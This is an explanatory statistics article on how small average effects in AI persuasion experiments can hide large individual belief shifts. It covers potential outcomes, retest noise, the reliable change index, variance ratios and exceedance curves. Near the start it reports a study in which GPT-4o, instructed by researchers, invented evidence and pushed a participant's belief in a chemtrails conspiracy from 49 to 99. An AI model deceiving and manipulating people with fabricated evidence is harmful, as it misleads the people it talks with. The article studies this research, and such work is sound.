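# Detecting large individual belief shifts behind small average effects in AI persuasion experiments

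## What a small average leaves open

AI persuasion experiments test whether talking to a chatbot changes what people believe. Researchers recruit participants online and ask them to rate a belief or a political opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot built on a large language model then argues for one side, and the participants rate the same thing again. The abstract nearly always reports an average change, such as three or ten points. That average is equally consistent with everyone shifting slightly and with most people staying where they were while a few changed a lot.

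*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who looks like one of the few whose beliefs changed a lot. This person initially put the chance that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control behavior at 49 out of 100. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was writing that "we need to stand up to people in power" and rated the claim at 99. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims, and the participant's final rating was 10.

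In the same study, people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory ended, on average, 11.9 points higher than they began. The correction then lowered their average by 15.4 points, leaving it about three points below its starting level. The chemtrails participant rose 50 points and then fell 89, roughly four times the average increase and six times the average decrease.

Costello and colleagues picked this case to illustrate what the model can do to a hesitant person, so we can't infer from it how common such responses are. We can't infer that from the average either, because a mean rise of 11.9 points could occur with many such people or with only this one among several hundred others who each moved by about 12 points.

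### The standard experiment

Most of this research follows one template. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) applied it on the largest scale so far, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A participant first passes a short writing test, reads a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI, and answers demographic questions. The survey software then draws a political issue at random. The participant rates three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explains their view in a text box.

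The software then randomly assigned participants either to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the chatbot group, it also randomized which model each participant talked to, which rhetorical strategy the model followed, and whether it was given any information about the participant. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. Right afterwards, they rated the same three statements again.

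The experiment includes a control group because some ratings would change between the first and second asking even without a chatbot. People reconsider, read the question a little differently, or place the slider a few points to the left. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore define the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' mean *second* ratings. Because assignment was random, the groups differ systematically only in the conversation. The first rating mainly makes the comparison more precise. People who start high tend to finish high, and adjusting for this removes much of the random variation from the estimated difference.

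Costello and colleagues ran no such control group. They explain that earlier studies with the same procedure had found essentially no average change among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. This is a fair defence of their averages, but it doesn't cover individual ratings, because those earlier participants' ratings could have risen and fallen in ways that cancelled out.

A smaller weakness of the template is dropout. In the British studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after randomization and before the second rating, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues filled each gap with the person's first rating, which assumes no change, and their main results held. This resolves the problem for an average effect of nine points. But a missing 3% is a much bigger problem when the question is about the most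 affected 5% of people, because nobody knows whether those who left were bored, unmoved or upset.

### Two outcomes, only one of which anyone sees

Statisticians describe what such an experiment estimates with two numbers for each person, called potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for the rating a person would give after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0) for the rating the same person would give at the same moment without it. The *individual effect* is the difference:

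individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The *average treatment effect* is the mean of this difference over everyone in the study.

For the chemtrails participant Y(1) is 99. Y(0) is unknown and will stay unknown, because this person did have the conversation. It is tempting to put 49 in its place, but 49 is what the participant said beforehand. On a second asking, with no chatbot in between, the answer might have been 55, in which case the individual effect was 44 points. Or it might have been 40, and then the effect was 59. What the data contain is a *change score*, the rating afterwards minus the rating before. Call the first rating B. For someone who had the conversation, the change score splits into two parts:

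Y(1) − B = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − B]

The first bracket is the individual effect, and the second is the drift that would have occurred anyway. The spread of change scores among people who received no persuasion is the *retest noise*. Researchers can measure this spread with a control group, but they still can't tell how much drift went into any one treated person's score.

A trial can estimate the average effect without observing any individual effect because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means. The treated participants are a random sample of everyone in the study, so their mean rating estimates the mean of Y(1). The controls are also a random sample, so their mean rating estimates the mean of Y(0). The difference between these two means estimates the average treatment effect, even though we don't know which Y(1) belongs with which Y(0). The share of people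 whose individual effect exceeded 30 points can't be estimated this way, because it depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within each person.

### What the published averages measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the template during the 2024 American presidential, 2025 Canadian federal and 2025 Polish presidential elections. Their scale ran from full preference for one candidate to full preference for the rival. Every participant talked to a partisan chatbot, which was randomly assigned to favor one of the candidates. The different teams' main results therefore rest on different comparisons.

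| Study | Comparison | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, average condition | persuasive conversation vs. none | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, most persuasive conditions | persuasive conversation vs. none | 15.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o, arguing for the theory | after vs. before | 11.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o, arguing against it | before vs. after | 12.9 |
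| Lin and colleagues, United States | pro-Trump vs. pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | pro-Poilievre vs. pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | pro-Nawrocki vs. pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 |

The 15.9 figure comes from a search for the strongest combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. A machine-learning procedure selected the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, and the researchers then measured how persuasive they had actually been.

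The American figure of 2.9 points is the difference between two groups whose chatbots argued opposite sides, so it combines the effects of both chatbots. If the two had been equally effective, each would have moved its participants by about 1.5 points. Measured the same way, the two conspiracy rows of the table give a gap of nearly 25 points. An average treatment effect as defined above requires a neutral comparison, and among the experiments of Lin and colleagues, only the one on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalizing psychedelic substances had a control group. In that experiment, the conversation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7) and lowered it among strong supporters by 5.6 points. The group of strong opponents had only 99 people.

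A confidence interval around an average effect shows how precisely the experiment estimated that average, not how much individuals varied. For the American election, with 2,306 participants, the interval around 2.9 runs from 2.0 to 3.7. The experiment therefore estimated the average gap to within about a point, but the typical person's shift could still fall outside that range. With a hundred times as many participants, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but individuals would vary just as much.

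Subgroup averages show that effects were not identical for everyone. Among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's stance, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Under the most persuasive conditions, the effect in this group was 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University summary, reports a similar split for the American election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Part of the British difference may be due to room on the scale, since a person who starts at 20 can rise further than one who starts at 80. Even within the group that disagreed, the average doesn't show whether everyone moved 15 points or half moved 30 and the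 rest didn't move.

### Five populations with the same average

In a hypothetical example, five populations, each with 1,000 people, have the same average treatment effect of exactly 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

In population A, everyone moves by 3 points. In B, half the people move by 6 points and the other half do not move. In C, 10% move by 30 points and the rest do not move. In D, only 5% move, but they move by 60 points, which is more than the chemtrails participant's belief rose. In E, which includes a backlash, 20% move 30 points toward the chatbot's position, 10% move 30 points away from it, and 70% do not move.

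The mean in each case is the share of people who move multiplied by how far they move. This gives 0.10 × 30 = 3 for C and 0.05 × 60 = 3 for D. For E, the backlash is subtracted: 0.20 × 30 − 0.10 × 30 = 6 − 3 = 3. The chatbot produces the same net movement in every case, but it is distributed differently across people.

The standard measure of how unequally they are shared out is the variance of the individual effects: the mean of the squared effects, minus the square of the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is back in points on the scale and easier to picture. For population C the calculation runs:

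variance = 0.10 × 30² − 3² = 90 − 9 = 81

The SD is therefore 9 points. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Population | Who moves, per 1,000 people | Mean effect | Variance of effects | SD of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 by +3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 500 by +6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 100 by +30 | 3 | 81 | 9 |
| D | 50 by +60 | 3 | 171 | 13.1 |
| E | 200 by +30, 100 by −30 | 3 | 261 | 16.2 |

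Within each of populations A to D, everyone who moves does so by the same amount s, and the mean is fixed at 3, so the variance is 3 × (s − 3). It therefore increases with the size of the shift, even though fewer people move. In population E, shifts in opposite directions cancel in the mean but add to the variance. E has the largest variance of the five, although nobody in it moves as far as the 50 people in D. A large variance therefore indicates that effects are unequal, but doesn't prove that a few people had extreme ones.

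In all five populations, people's ratings also vary between tests for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The example assumes this retest noise is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 points, and has the same distribution for everyone, whatever the chatbot's effect on them. About a third of people who never talked to a persuasive chatbot would then still differ from their own first rating by more than 12 points, up or down. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The example also ignores, for now, the limits of the scale. Someone who starts at 70 cannot rise by 60 points. The chemtrails participant had room to move 51 points and moved 50.

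Comparing only the two group means would give a difference of 3 points in every one of these populations, even in a perfectly executed trial of unlimited size. If nobody moves away from the chatbot's position, the mean does limit how many people can have moved a lot. With an average of 3 points, at most 10% of people can have moved by 30 points or more, because 10% moving 30 points already accounts for the whole average. At most 5% can have moved by 60 points or more. Populations C and D are exactly at these limits.

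The ceilings are high for real averages. The 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would allow up to 31% of participants to have moved by 30 points. If the chatbot caused all of the 11.9-point rise that Costello and colleagues measured, up to 24% of that group could have moved by 50 points, as the chemtrails participant did. Even these ceilings no longer hold if backlash moved some participants in the opposite direction, as in E, where 20% moved by 30 points.

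Hackenburg and colleagues favor "small amounts of heterogeneity" in how people respond, based on their test of personalization. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and personalization can help only if different people respond differently to different messages. The inference is sound for that kind of difference, in which the best argument for one person is a poor one for another. But it does not exclude a population like D. If the 50 movable people there would have shifted by 60 points whatever argument they heard, and the other 950 would not have shifted for any argument, tailoring the message would gain nothing even though the effects were very unequal.

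### When the difference matters

Two of the election study's referees raised concerns about the small average effect in reports that *Nature* published under the manuscript's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand). One doubted that a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale would meaningfully influence an election. Another asked what the shift consisted of. This referee wrote that the effect would be "intangible" if committed supporters had only moved from 100 to 98, and asked for a separate analysis of people who had switched sides.

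How much the composition matters depends on the concern. The result of a close vote depends on net movement, so losses offset gains. A campaign concerned only with that result could treat populations C and E as much the same. In C, 100 people in every thousand move 30 points toward the campaign's side, while in E, 200 do and another 100 move 30 points away. The composition still matters somewhat, because a three-point shift changes a vote only for someone already close to switching, but opposite movements of equal size largely cancel out.

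Harm to one person is not cancelled by a benefit to another. Someone who becomes nearly certain that the government is spraying the population is no better off because a stranger became more skeptical. By that standard, C has 100 people per thousand whose views moved by 30 points and E has 300, while A has no one whose shift is a concern. If D were scaled up to a million users, 50,000 of them would have moved by 60 points, and the average would still be 3.

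## Noise, regression to the mean and scale limits in before-and-after change

A participant rates a claim at 52, talks to a persuasive chatbot for nine minutes, and then rates the claim at 76, a change score of 24 points. This can happen even in population A, where the chatbot moves every person by exactly 3 points.

### What goes into one change score

Subtracting the individual effect from a change score leaves Y(0) − B, which mixes two different things. A belief can really shift between the two askings, and each rating can miss the belief the person holds at that moment. Write e₁ for the amount by which the first rating misses it and e₂ for the amount by which the second does. Then

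change score = individual effect + drift + e₂ − e₁

Drift here means only the real shift in belief that would have happened without the conversation. The formula assumes that the second rating would be off by the same amount with or without the chatbot.

Suppose the participant held the belief at 60. They skimmed the statement, misread it as a stronger claim, and answered 52, so e₁ is −8. Writing out their reasons in the text box made them a little surer, which is a drift of +4. The chatbot added its 3 points, bringing the belief to 67. They then hurried to finish and let go of the slider at 76, so e₂ is +9. The measured change is 3 + 4 + 9 + 8 = 24 points, and the chatbot accounts for an eighth of it.

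The wording of the statement is another source of error. In conspiracy experiments, a language model usually condenses the participant's own account into one sentence, which the participant then rates. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this method to test which features of a chatbot conversation reduce conspiracy beliefs. Its second experiment excluded 88 people who said the sentence misrepresented their view. Others may have accepted a sentence that was slightly inaccurate and read it differently the second time.

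Beliefs can drift in the same direction across a whole group. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) had control groups rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, without correcting any of them. Average belief rose slightly, which the researchers attributed to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Comparison with a control group removes a shared shift like this from the average effect. Accidental slider movements mostly cancel out in an average even without a control group, but they widen the spread of change scores.

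### Regression to the mean

People who give an extreme first rating tend to give a less extreme second one, even if nothing happens in between. Some people who answer 90 have a true belief of 95 and answered too low, while others have a true belief of 85 and answered too high. If moderate views are more common than extreme ones, more of these people are at 85 than at 95, so their second ratings average less than 90.

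The statistician Stephen Senn gives a medical example in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018). A patient qualifies for a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90. After she takes the drug, it is 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be 125/85 and it happened to be high at enrollment and low later.

The size of regression to the mean depends on the test-retest correlation r, which is the correlation between two ratings by the same untreated people. If the ratings have the same mean M and the same spread both times, and are linearly related, people who first answer x will on average answer M + r(x − M) the second time. With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.9, people who first answer 90 will on average answer 86 the second time. That 4-point drop is larger than the average effect in any of the five example populations.

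Selecting participants for strong beliefs makes regression to the mean likely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand analyzed only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, and the average starting rating was about 81. Their second experiment therefore included a control group that chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by an average of 1.4 points in this group and 14.6 points among people whose chatbot argued against the theory, a larger fall than regression to the mean can explain.

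A flat control average is weaker evidence against regression to the mean when the direction of persuasion depends on the first rating. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it always pushed ratings in the same direction as regression to the mean. Control ratings averaged 5.4 before and after, but they included both high and low starting ratings, whose movements toward the middle could cancel out. The informative comparison is with control ratings that started equally high or low. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation.

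In the study with the chemtrails participant, Costello and colleagues instead selected people for being uncertain, randomizing only those who rated their theory strictly between 25 and 75. The average in such a group hardly regresses, because it is already near the middle of the scale. But the spread can grow, because some people with firmer views will have rated their theory inside that range by error, and their second rating can fall outside it. If ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 50, standard deviation 27 and a test-retest correlation of 0.9, the spread of ratings in the selected group grows from about 14 points to about 17 even without a conversation. Costello and colleagues reduced this problem by also having a language model check whether each person's written description expressed real ambivalence. Still, because the entry rule excluded people near 0 and 100, finding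 more people there after a conversation than before it isn't evidence of persuasion.

### Scale limits and favorite numbers

A person who starts at 81 can fall 81 points but rise only 19. The average start in *Just the Facts* was about 81, so if the chatbot had backfired badly on some believers, their ratings could barely have shown it. Even the 25-to-75 rule doesn't give both directions equal room. A person must start at 60 or below to rise 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall 40. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the average start was 55, which leaves 10 points more room for falls than for rises. A count of large shifts in each direction partly reflects that difference in room.

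Retest noise is also lopsided near 0 and 100, because someone who is completely certain that a claim is true can only err downward, and it is often smaller there than in the middle of the scale. Treating the noise as the same for everyone, as in the running example, is a simplification.

Many people answer a 0 to 100 slider with round numbers or labeled points. In both *Just the Facts* experiments, about 4% of participants started at exactly 50, which the slider labeled "Uncertain". Someone who only answers in tens must move at least 10 points to register any change. Someone who moves from "Uncertain" to the end labeled "Definitely true" has a change score of 50, although they may have picked the second label after becoming only fairly convinced. Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted only increases of two points or more on their 0 to 10 scale, because a person whose belief stays at 7.5 might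 round down once and up the next time.

### Careless answers, dropout and politeness

Careless participants have little effect on an average, but they can account for most of the largest change scores. Someone who drags the slider to a random point each time has a one-in-eight chance of appearing to rise by at least 50 points. If 40 out of 1,000 untreated people answered like this, about five would appear to rise by that much and about five would appear to fall by that much. The retest noise in the running example would produce a rise that large in only about one person in 65,000.

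Costello and colleagues recruited from an online marketplace that they say is known for inattentive, bot-like and duplicate respondents. They screened respondents in several ways before and during the survey, and they report that their main estimates hardly changed under different screening thresholds. But those estimates are mostly averages, and a few undetected random clickers could leave an average almost unchanged while adding noticeably to the tail of large shifts.

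Dropout can also hide part of the tail, as in the British studies. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of those who began the persuasive dialogue left before the second rating, compared with 2.4% of controls and 0.8% of people who received a single persuasive message. Some left after a technical failure kept the AI's first message from arriving, but the persuasive dialogue still had the highest dropout rate when these cases were excluded. The estimated average effect again changed little, falling from 13.2 to 12.5 points when those who left were assumed not to have changed.

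Participants may also report a change because they think the researchers want one. *Just the Facts* partly tested this by telling one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, which should have made it easier to give the desired answer. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the standard instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Costello and colleagues add that chatbots promoting conspiracy theories raised belief without significantly raising people's willingness to post in favor of them, although the pressure to please should have been the same for both questions. These results make a wish to please the researchers an unlikely explanation for the averages. They are weaker evidence about individuals, since a handful of very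 large change scores could come from a few especially obliging participants.

### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists faced the same problem when they wanted to say whether a particular patient had improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a test called the reliable change index, which divides a person's change score by the spread of change scores to expect if nobody had really changed:

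standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

S_diff = √2 × standard error of measurement

reliable change index = (second rating − first rating) / S_diff

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is again the test-retest correlation. The formula includes √2 because both ratings contain error. If the errors are normally distributed, an index beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time without real change. In Jacobson and Truax's example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. S_diff is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, so they conclude that the patient has changed.

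A standard deviation of 27 is realistic for attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports 27.4 for a single slider question about a policy. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of measurement is 27 × √0.1, or 8.5 points, and S_diff is 12.1 points, rounded to 12 for the retest noise in the running example. Multiplying 12 by 1.96 gives a cutoff of about 23.5 points.

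That cutoff is set so that 2.5% of untreated people will exceed it in each direction. In an untreated group of 1,000, about 25 people would appear to have moved reliably toward the chatbot's position and another 25 away from it, though none of them had talked to it.

The cutoff is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Test-retest correlation | Retest noise (points) | 95% cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
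| 0.95 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.90 | 12.1 | 23.7 |
| 0.80 | 17.1 | 33.5 |
| 0.50 | 27.0 | 52.9 |

A correlation of 0.9 seems reasonable for a second rating minutes after the first. The standard errors in *Just the Facts* allow a rough check. One of its regressions estimates the average change of the 203 controls with a standard error of 0.70 points. A standard error is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so the controls' change scores had a standard deviation of about 0.70 × √203, or 10 points. The same calculation gives about 9 for 258 controls from an earlier experiment, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand reanalyze. Noise of 10 points would correspond to a correlation of 0.93 among people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 27. In the *Just the Facts* sample it corresponds to only about 0.78, because the study admitted only believers, which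 cut the standard deviation of the first ratings to 15. We therefore can't simply use a correlation from one sample in the formula for another.

Ratings are much less stable over longer gaps and for less familiar claims. In the control groups of Swire-Thompson and colleagues, an average of 24% to 25% of people raised their rating of a claim by at least two points out of ten over three weeks. In the running example, about 5% would rise by the equivalent 20 points. Some of the claims were obscure, such as one about the ingredients of Marmite, and the researchers chose a sample size that allowed for test-retest correlations as low as 0.3 to 0.5. They point out that reliability can be low because the question measures the belief badly or because people have no settled belief to measure.

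With 12 points of noise, the chemtrails participant's 50-point rise has an index of 4.2, far above the cutoff. With a correlation of 0.5, the index would be just below the cutoff. The short interval and the participant's own messages also suggest that the change was real. But the index only tests whether the change was zero, so it doesn't establish that the effect was 50 points. Costello and colleagues chose a striking case to illustrate their result, so errors and drift probably contributed more to this rise than they would for a typical participant. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review, describes continuing debate about how to adjust the index for practice effects, which are shifts caused by having taken the test before. The basic formula assumes there are no practice effects, and it can't be used to separate a chatbot's effect from drift.

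### The objection to counting "responders"

Applying such a cutoff to everyone who talked to the chatbot can misidentify who was persuaded, because measurements vary even when the effect is the same for everyone. Senn has long criticized the equivalent practice in medicine. In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), he imagines two asthma drugs, one of which improves every patient's lung function by exactly 250 milliliters more than the other. Doctors consider a difference of 200 milliliters worthwhile. If single measurements vary by 100 milliliters from one occasion to the next, 36% of patients will show a difference below 200. Researchers would label them non-responders, although the better drug helps them as much as everyone else.

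Population A leads to the reverse mistake. The chatbot's effect on everyone is 3 points, far below the 23.5-point cutoff. With retest noise added, about 44 people in 1,000 exceed the cutoff upward and about 14 downward. A researcher who compared the personalities of the 44 and the 14 would be trying to explain random error.

Senn also objects that "responder" suggests a lasting trait. He describes a trial in which 71 patients took two doses of the same drug. Eight responded to the lower dose but not to the higher one, which makes little sense if response is a fixed property of the patient. He thinks response more likely varied from occasion to occasion. Likewise, a participant who moves 30 points in one conversation might not move in another, and only repeated measurement of the same person can show whether this happens.

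He criticizes baselines as a poor stand-in for what would have happened without treatment, and drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States discourage using them as controls. A control group that chats about something else, for the same length of time and on the same website, shows how often change scores exceed 23.5 points without treatment. Its scores include the effects of drift, rounding, random clicking and the ends of the scale, so researchers don't need to borrow a correlation from another study. If 25 of 1,000 controls and 100 of 1,000 treated people exceed the cutoff, noise is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

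Researchers can also use a repeated baseline, asking everyone twice before the conversation, using the first rating to decide who enters, and measuring change from the second. Most of the regression to the mean then happens before the conversation starts, and the difference between the two ratings shows how noisy the question is. But people may remember their earlier rating and repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

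Even with either remedy, the extra people above the cutoff can't be counted as large effects. In population A, 44 treated people exceed the cutoff, compared with 25 controls. The chatbot caused that excess of 19, but it moved those people only 3 points, and noise produced most of their measured change.

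## Comparing the spread and tails of change between groups

Counting the people above one cutoff uses very little of a trial's data. A trial with a control group yields change scores for both groups, and random assignment makes the retest noise the same in each, apart from chance. If the chatbot moved everyone by 3 points, the treated scores would have the same distribution as the control scores, shifted up by 3 points. Any difference other than a uniform shift suggests that the chatbot affected people unequally.

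### The variance ratio

The simplest comparison needs only the standard deviation of the change scores in each group. Dividing the treated group's variance by the control group's gives the variance ratio, which is 1 if the chatbot has the same effect on everyone.

In population C, where 10% of people move by 30 points, the individual effects have a variance of 81 and the retest noise has a variance of 12², or 144. Because the noise in this example is unrelated to the effects, the variances add up to 225. The SD of the change scores is therefore 15 points in the treated group and 12 in the control group, and the variance ratio is 225/144, or 1.56. Medical researchers more often report the ratio of the SDs, here 1.25, and call it the variability ratio.

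Sample SDs also differ by chance. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, use the standard formula for the variance of the logarithm of the SD ratio, in which n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups:

1/(2(n₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(n₀ − 1))

By this formula, a trial needs about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting population C's extra spread at the 5% significance level. Without a first rating, researchers would have to compare final ratings, which also reflect lasting differences of opinion between people. If final ratings have an SD of 27 without the chatbot, population C's effects raise it only to 28.5, and detecting that increase takes about 2,800 people per group.

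The figure of 160 is optimistic because the formula assumes normally distributed scores. With heavy tails, a few extreme scores largely determine the sample variance, so it varies a lot between samples. The tail in population C alone raises the requirement to about 185. Careless answers have a much larger effect, raising it to roughly 850 if 4% of people in each group set the slider at random each time.

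A high ratio also doesn't show how the chatbot's effect varied between people. The ratio is 2.19 in population D, where a few people move very far, and 2.81 in population E, where the backlash adds to the spread. It would also rise if nine minutes of argument tired people and made them answer less carefully, even if the chatbot had changed everyone's belief equally. A control group that chats for just as long about something else guards against this.

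There is also no natural scale for judging the size of an SD ratio. *Understanding variability*, a review of such comparisons in psychiatry, suggests treating variability ratios of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6 as small, medium and large, but warns that interpretation depends on the question. By that guide, population D's SD ratio of 1.48 is closer to small than to medium.

### Equal spread with unequal effects

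A variance ratio of 1 is weak evidence that everyone responded alike. Bedoya, Bittarello and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional Impact Analysis*, a guide to studying more than average effects, give the general formula, which has a term that the running example set to zero:

variance of Y(1) = variance of Y(0) + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of effects with Y(0)

The covariance is negative if the chatbot raises ratings more among people who would otherwise have given low ones. This moves the bottom of the distribution closer to the middle, so the overall spread can stay the same or even shrink. For population C's final ratings to have the same variance as the control group's, the 10% who move would need to have averaged 13.5 points below the mean without the chatbot. That is a correlation of only −0.17 between people's effects and the ratings they would otherwise have given. Such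 a correlation is plausible, since Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot.

Change scores are less likely to hide population C's effects. They would do so only if the correlation between the effect and the change that would have happened anyway were about −0.38. Regression to the mean tends to push this correlation in the positive direction, because people who start low tend to drift upward and also have more room to be persuaded.

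Psychiatrists have argued for years about the same problem with antidepressants. The drugs beat placebo by an average of about 2 points on a 52-point depression scale, and many doctors believe this average hides a minority of patients who benefit greatly. Munkholm and colleagues compared the spread of outcomes in 222 placebo-controlled trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the standard deviations of change scores between the drug and placebo groups was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.02). They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to the individual patient.

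Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, analyzed 169 trials from the same database and put the ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. They considered large differences between patients unlikely but couldn't rule them out. Their formula shows why. When the two groups have the same SD, it reduces to

SD of effects = −2 × ρ × SD under placebo

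where ρ is the correlation between how much a patient would improve on placebo and how much the drug adds. If ρ is zero, equal spread does imply equal effects. But the SD under placebo was about 7.7 points, so a correlation of −0.42 would allow effects with an SD of 6.5 points around an average of 2. In that case many patients would benefit substantially, and many others would do worse on the drug than on placebo.

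Another research team concluded from the same database that the effects did vary. It had divided each group's SD by the group's mean improvement, which makes sense only if the SD grows in proportion to the mean. Volkmann and colleagues found that the SD was only about 1% larger when the mean improvement was 10% larger. Dividing by the mean would also be useless in most persuasion experiments, because the control group's mean change is close to zero.

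So the dispute depends largely on ρ, which is plausibly negative because patients who improve a lot on placebo have fewer symptoms left for a drug to relieve. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* reports an experiment in which the combined effect of a drug and a placebo was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was larger when the placebo effect was larger. The assumption about ρ can even reverse a result. According to *Understanding variability*, McCutcheon and colleagues first found that outcomes varied less on antipsychotic drugs than on placebo among 17,202 patients. When they reanalyzed the same patients without assuming a positive correlation, outcomes varied more on the drugs.

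A treatment that narrows the spread, giving a variance ratio below 1, must either affect people unequally or make their measurements more consistent, because effects unrelated to Y(0) can widen the spread but not narrow it. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of 208 trials from many areas of medicine, found an average variance ratio of 0.89.

Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the most direct criticism of the variance ratio in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*. All but one of them worked for Sumitomo Pharma America, a drug company with an interest in finding patients who respond well. They simulated a drug that helped only patients who would not have improved on placebo. A fifth of the patients gained 10 points and the rest gained nothing, yet the SD was smaller on the drug than on placebo.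 Their simulation is sound and describes a population much like C. It doesn't establish that real antidepressants work this way, but a variance ratio near 1 doesn't rule it out.

### Exceedance curves and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

An exceedance curve plots, for every number of points from 0 upward, the share of people whose change score was at least that large. Plotting the treated and control groups together shows whether extra spread comes from many moderate changes or a few very large ones, which a single SD can't show. A second pair of curves for changes in the opposite direction would show any backlash.

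The table gives three points on these curves for the running example, with retest noise included.

| Group | SD of change (points) | Rose by 30 or more | Rose by 50 or more | Fell by 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 12.0 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| A: everyone +3 | 12.0 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B: half +6 | 12.4 | 1.4% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| C: 10% +30 | 15.0 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
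| D: 5% +60 | 17.7 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| E: 20% +30, 10% −30 | 20.1 | 10.4% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

In population C, 5.6% of people rise by at least 30 points, about nine times the share among controls. The share is the same in population D, where the chatbot moves half as many people but moves them twice as far. The two populations differ clearly at a threshold of 50 points. A paper that reports only one threshold can therefore miss the difference between them, and a paper that picks its threshold after looking at the data can make a difference due to chance look important.

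The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't require a threshold. It uses all the change scores to find the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative curves, then gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if both groups had the same distribution. Researchers call this gap D, which is unrelated to population D. It ranges from 0 for identical curves to 1 for groups whose scores don't overlap.

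This test is bad at finding rare, large effects. In the running example, the gap is 0.10 for population A, 0.08 for population C and 0.05 for population D. With 1,000 people per group, the gap must exceed about 0.06 to be statistically significant. The test would therefore usually detect the chatbot that moves everyone by 3 points and usually miss the one that moves 50 people by 60 points. The gap compares the share of people in each group who fall on one side of a threshold, regardless of how far past it they are. If only 5% of people respond, the gap between the true distributions can't be larger than 0.05, even if those people's beliefs are completely reversed.

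To test whether effects are unequal, rather than whether there is any effect, Bedoya and colleagues suggest first subtracting each group's mean from its scores. The gap then becomes 0 for population A, 0.05 for C and 0.07 for D. Because the means are estimates, the usual significance threshold no longer applies. Researchers can instead use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. A significant result still doesn't show which part of the distribution differs, so readers also need the curves.

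### Quantile treatment effects

Researchers can also compare the two groups at the same percentile. If the 90th percentile of change scores is 15 points among controls and 23 in the treated group, the quantile treatment effect at the 90th percentile is 8 points. When the treatment affects everyone equally, as in population A, the quantile treatment effect is the same at every percentile.

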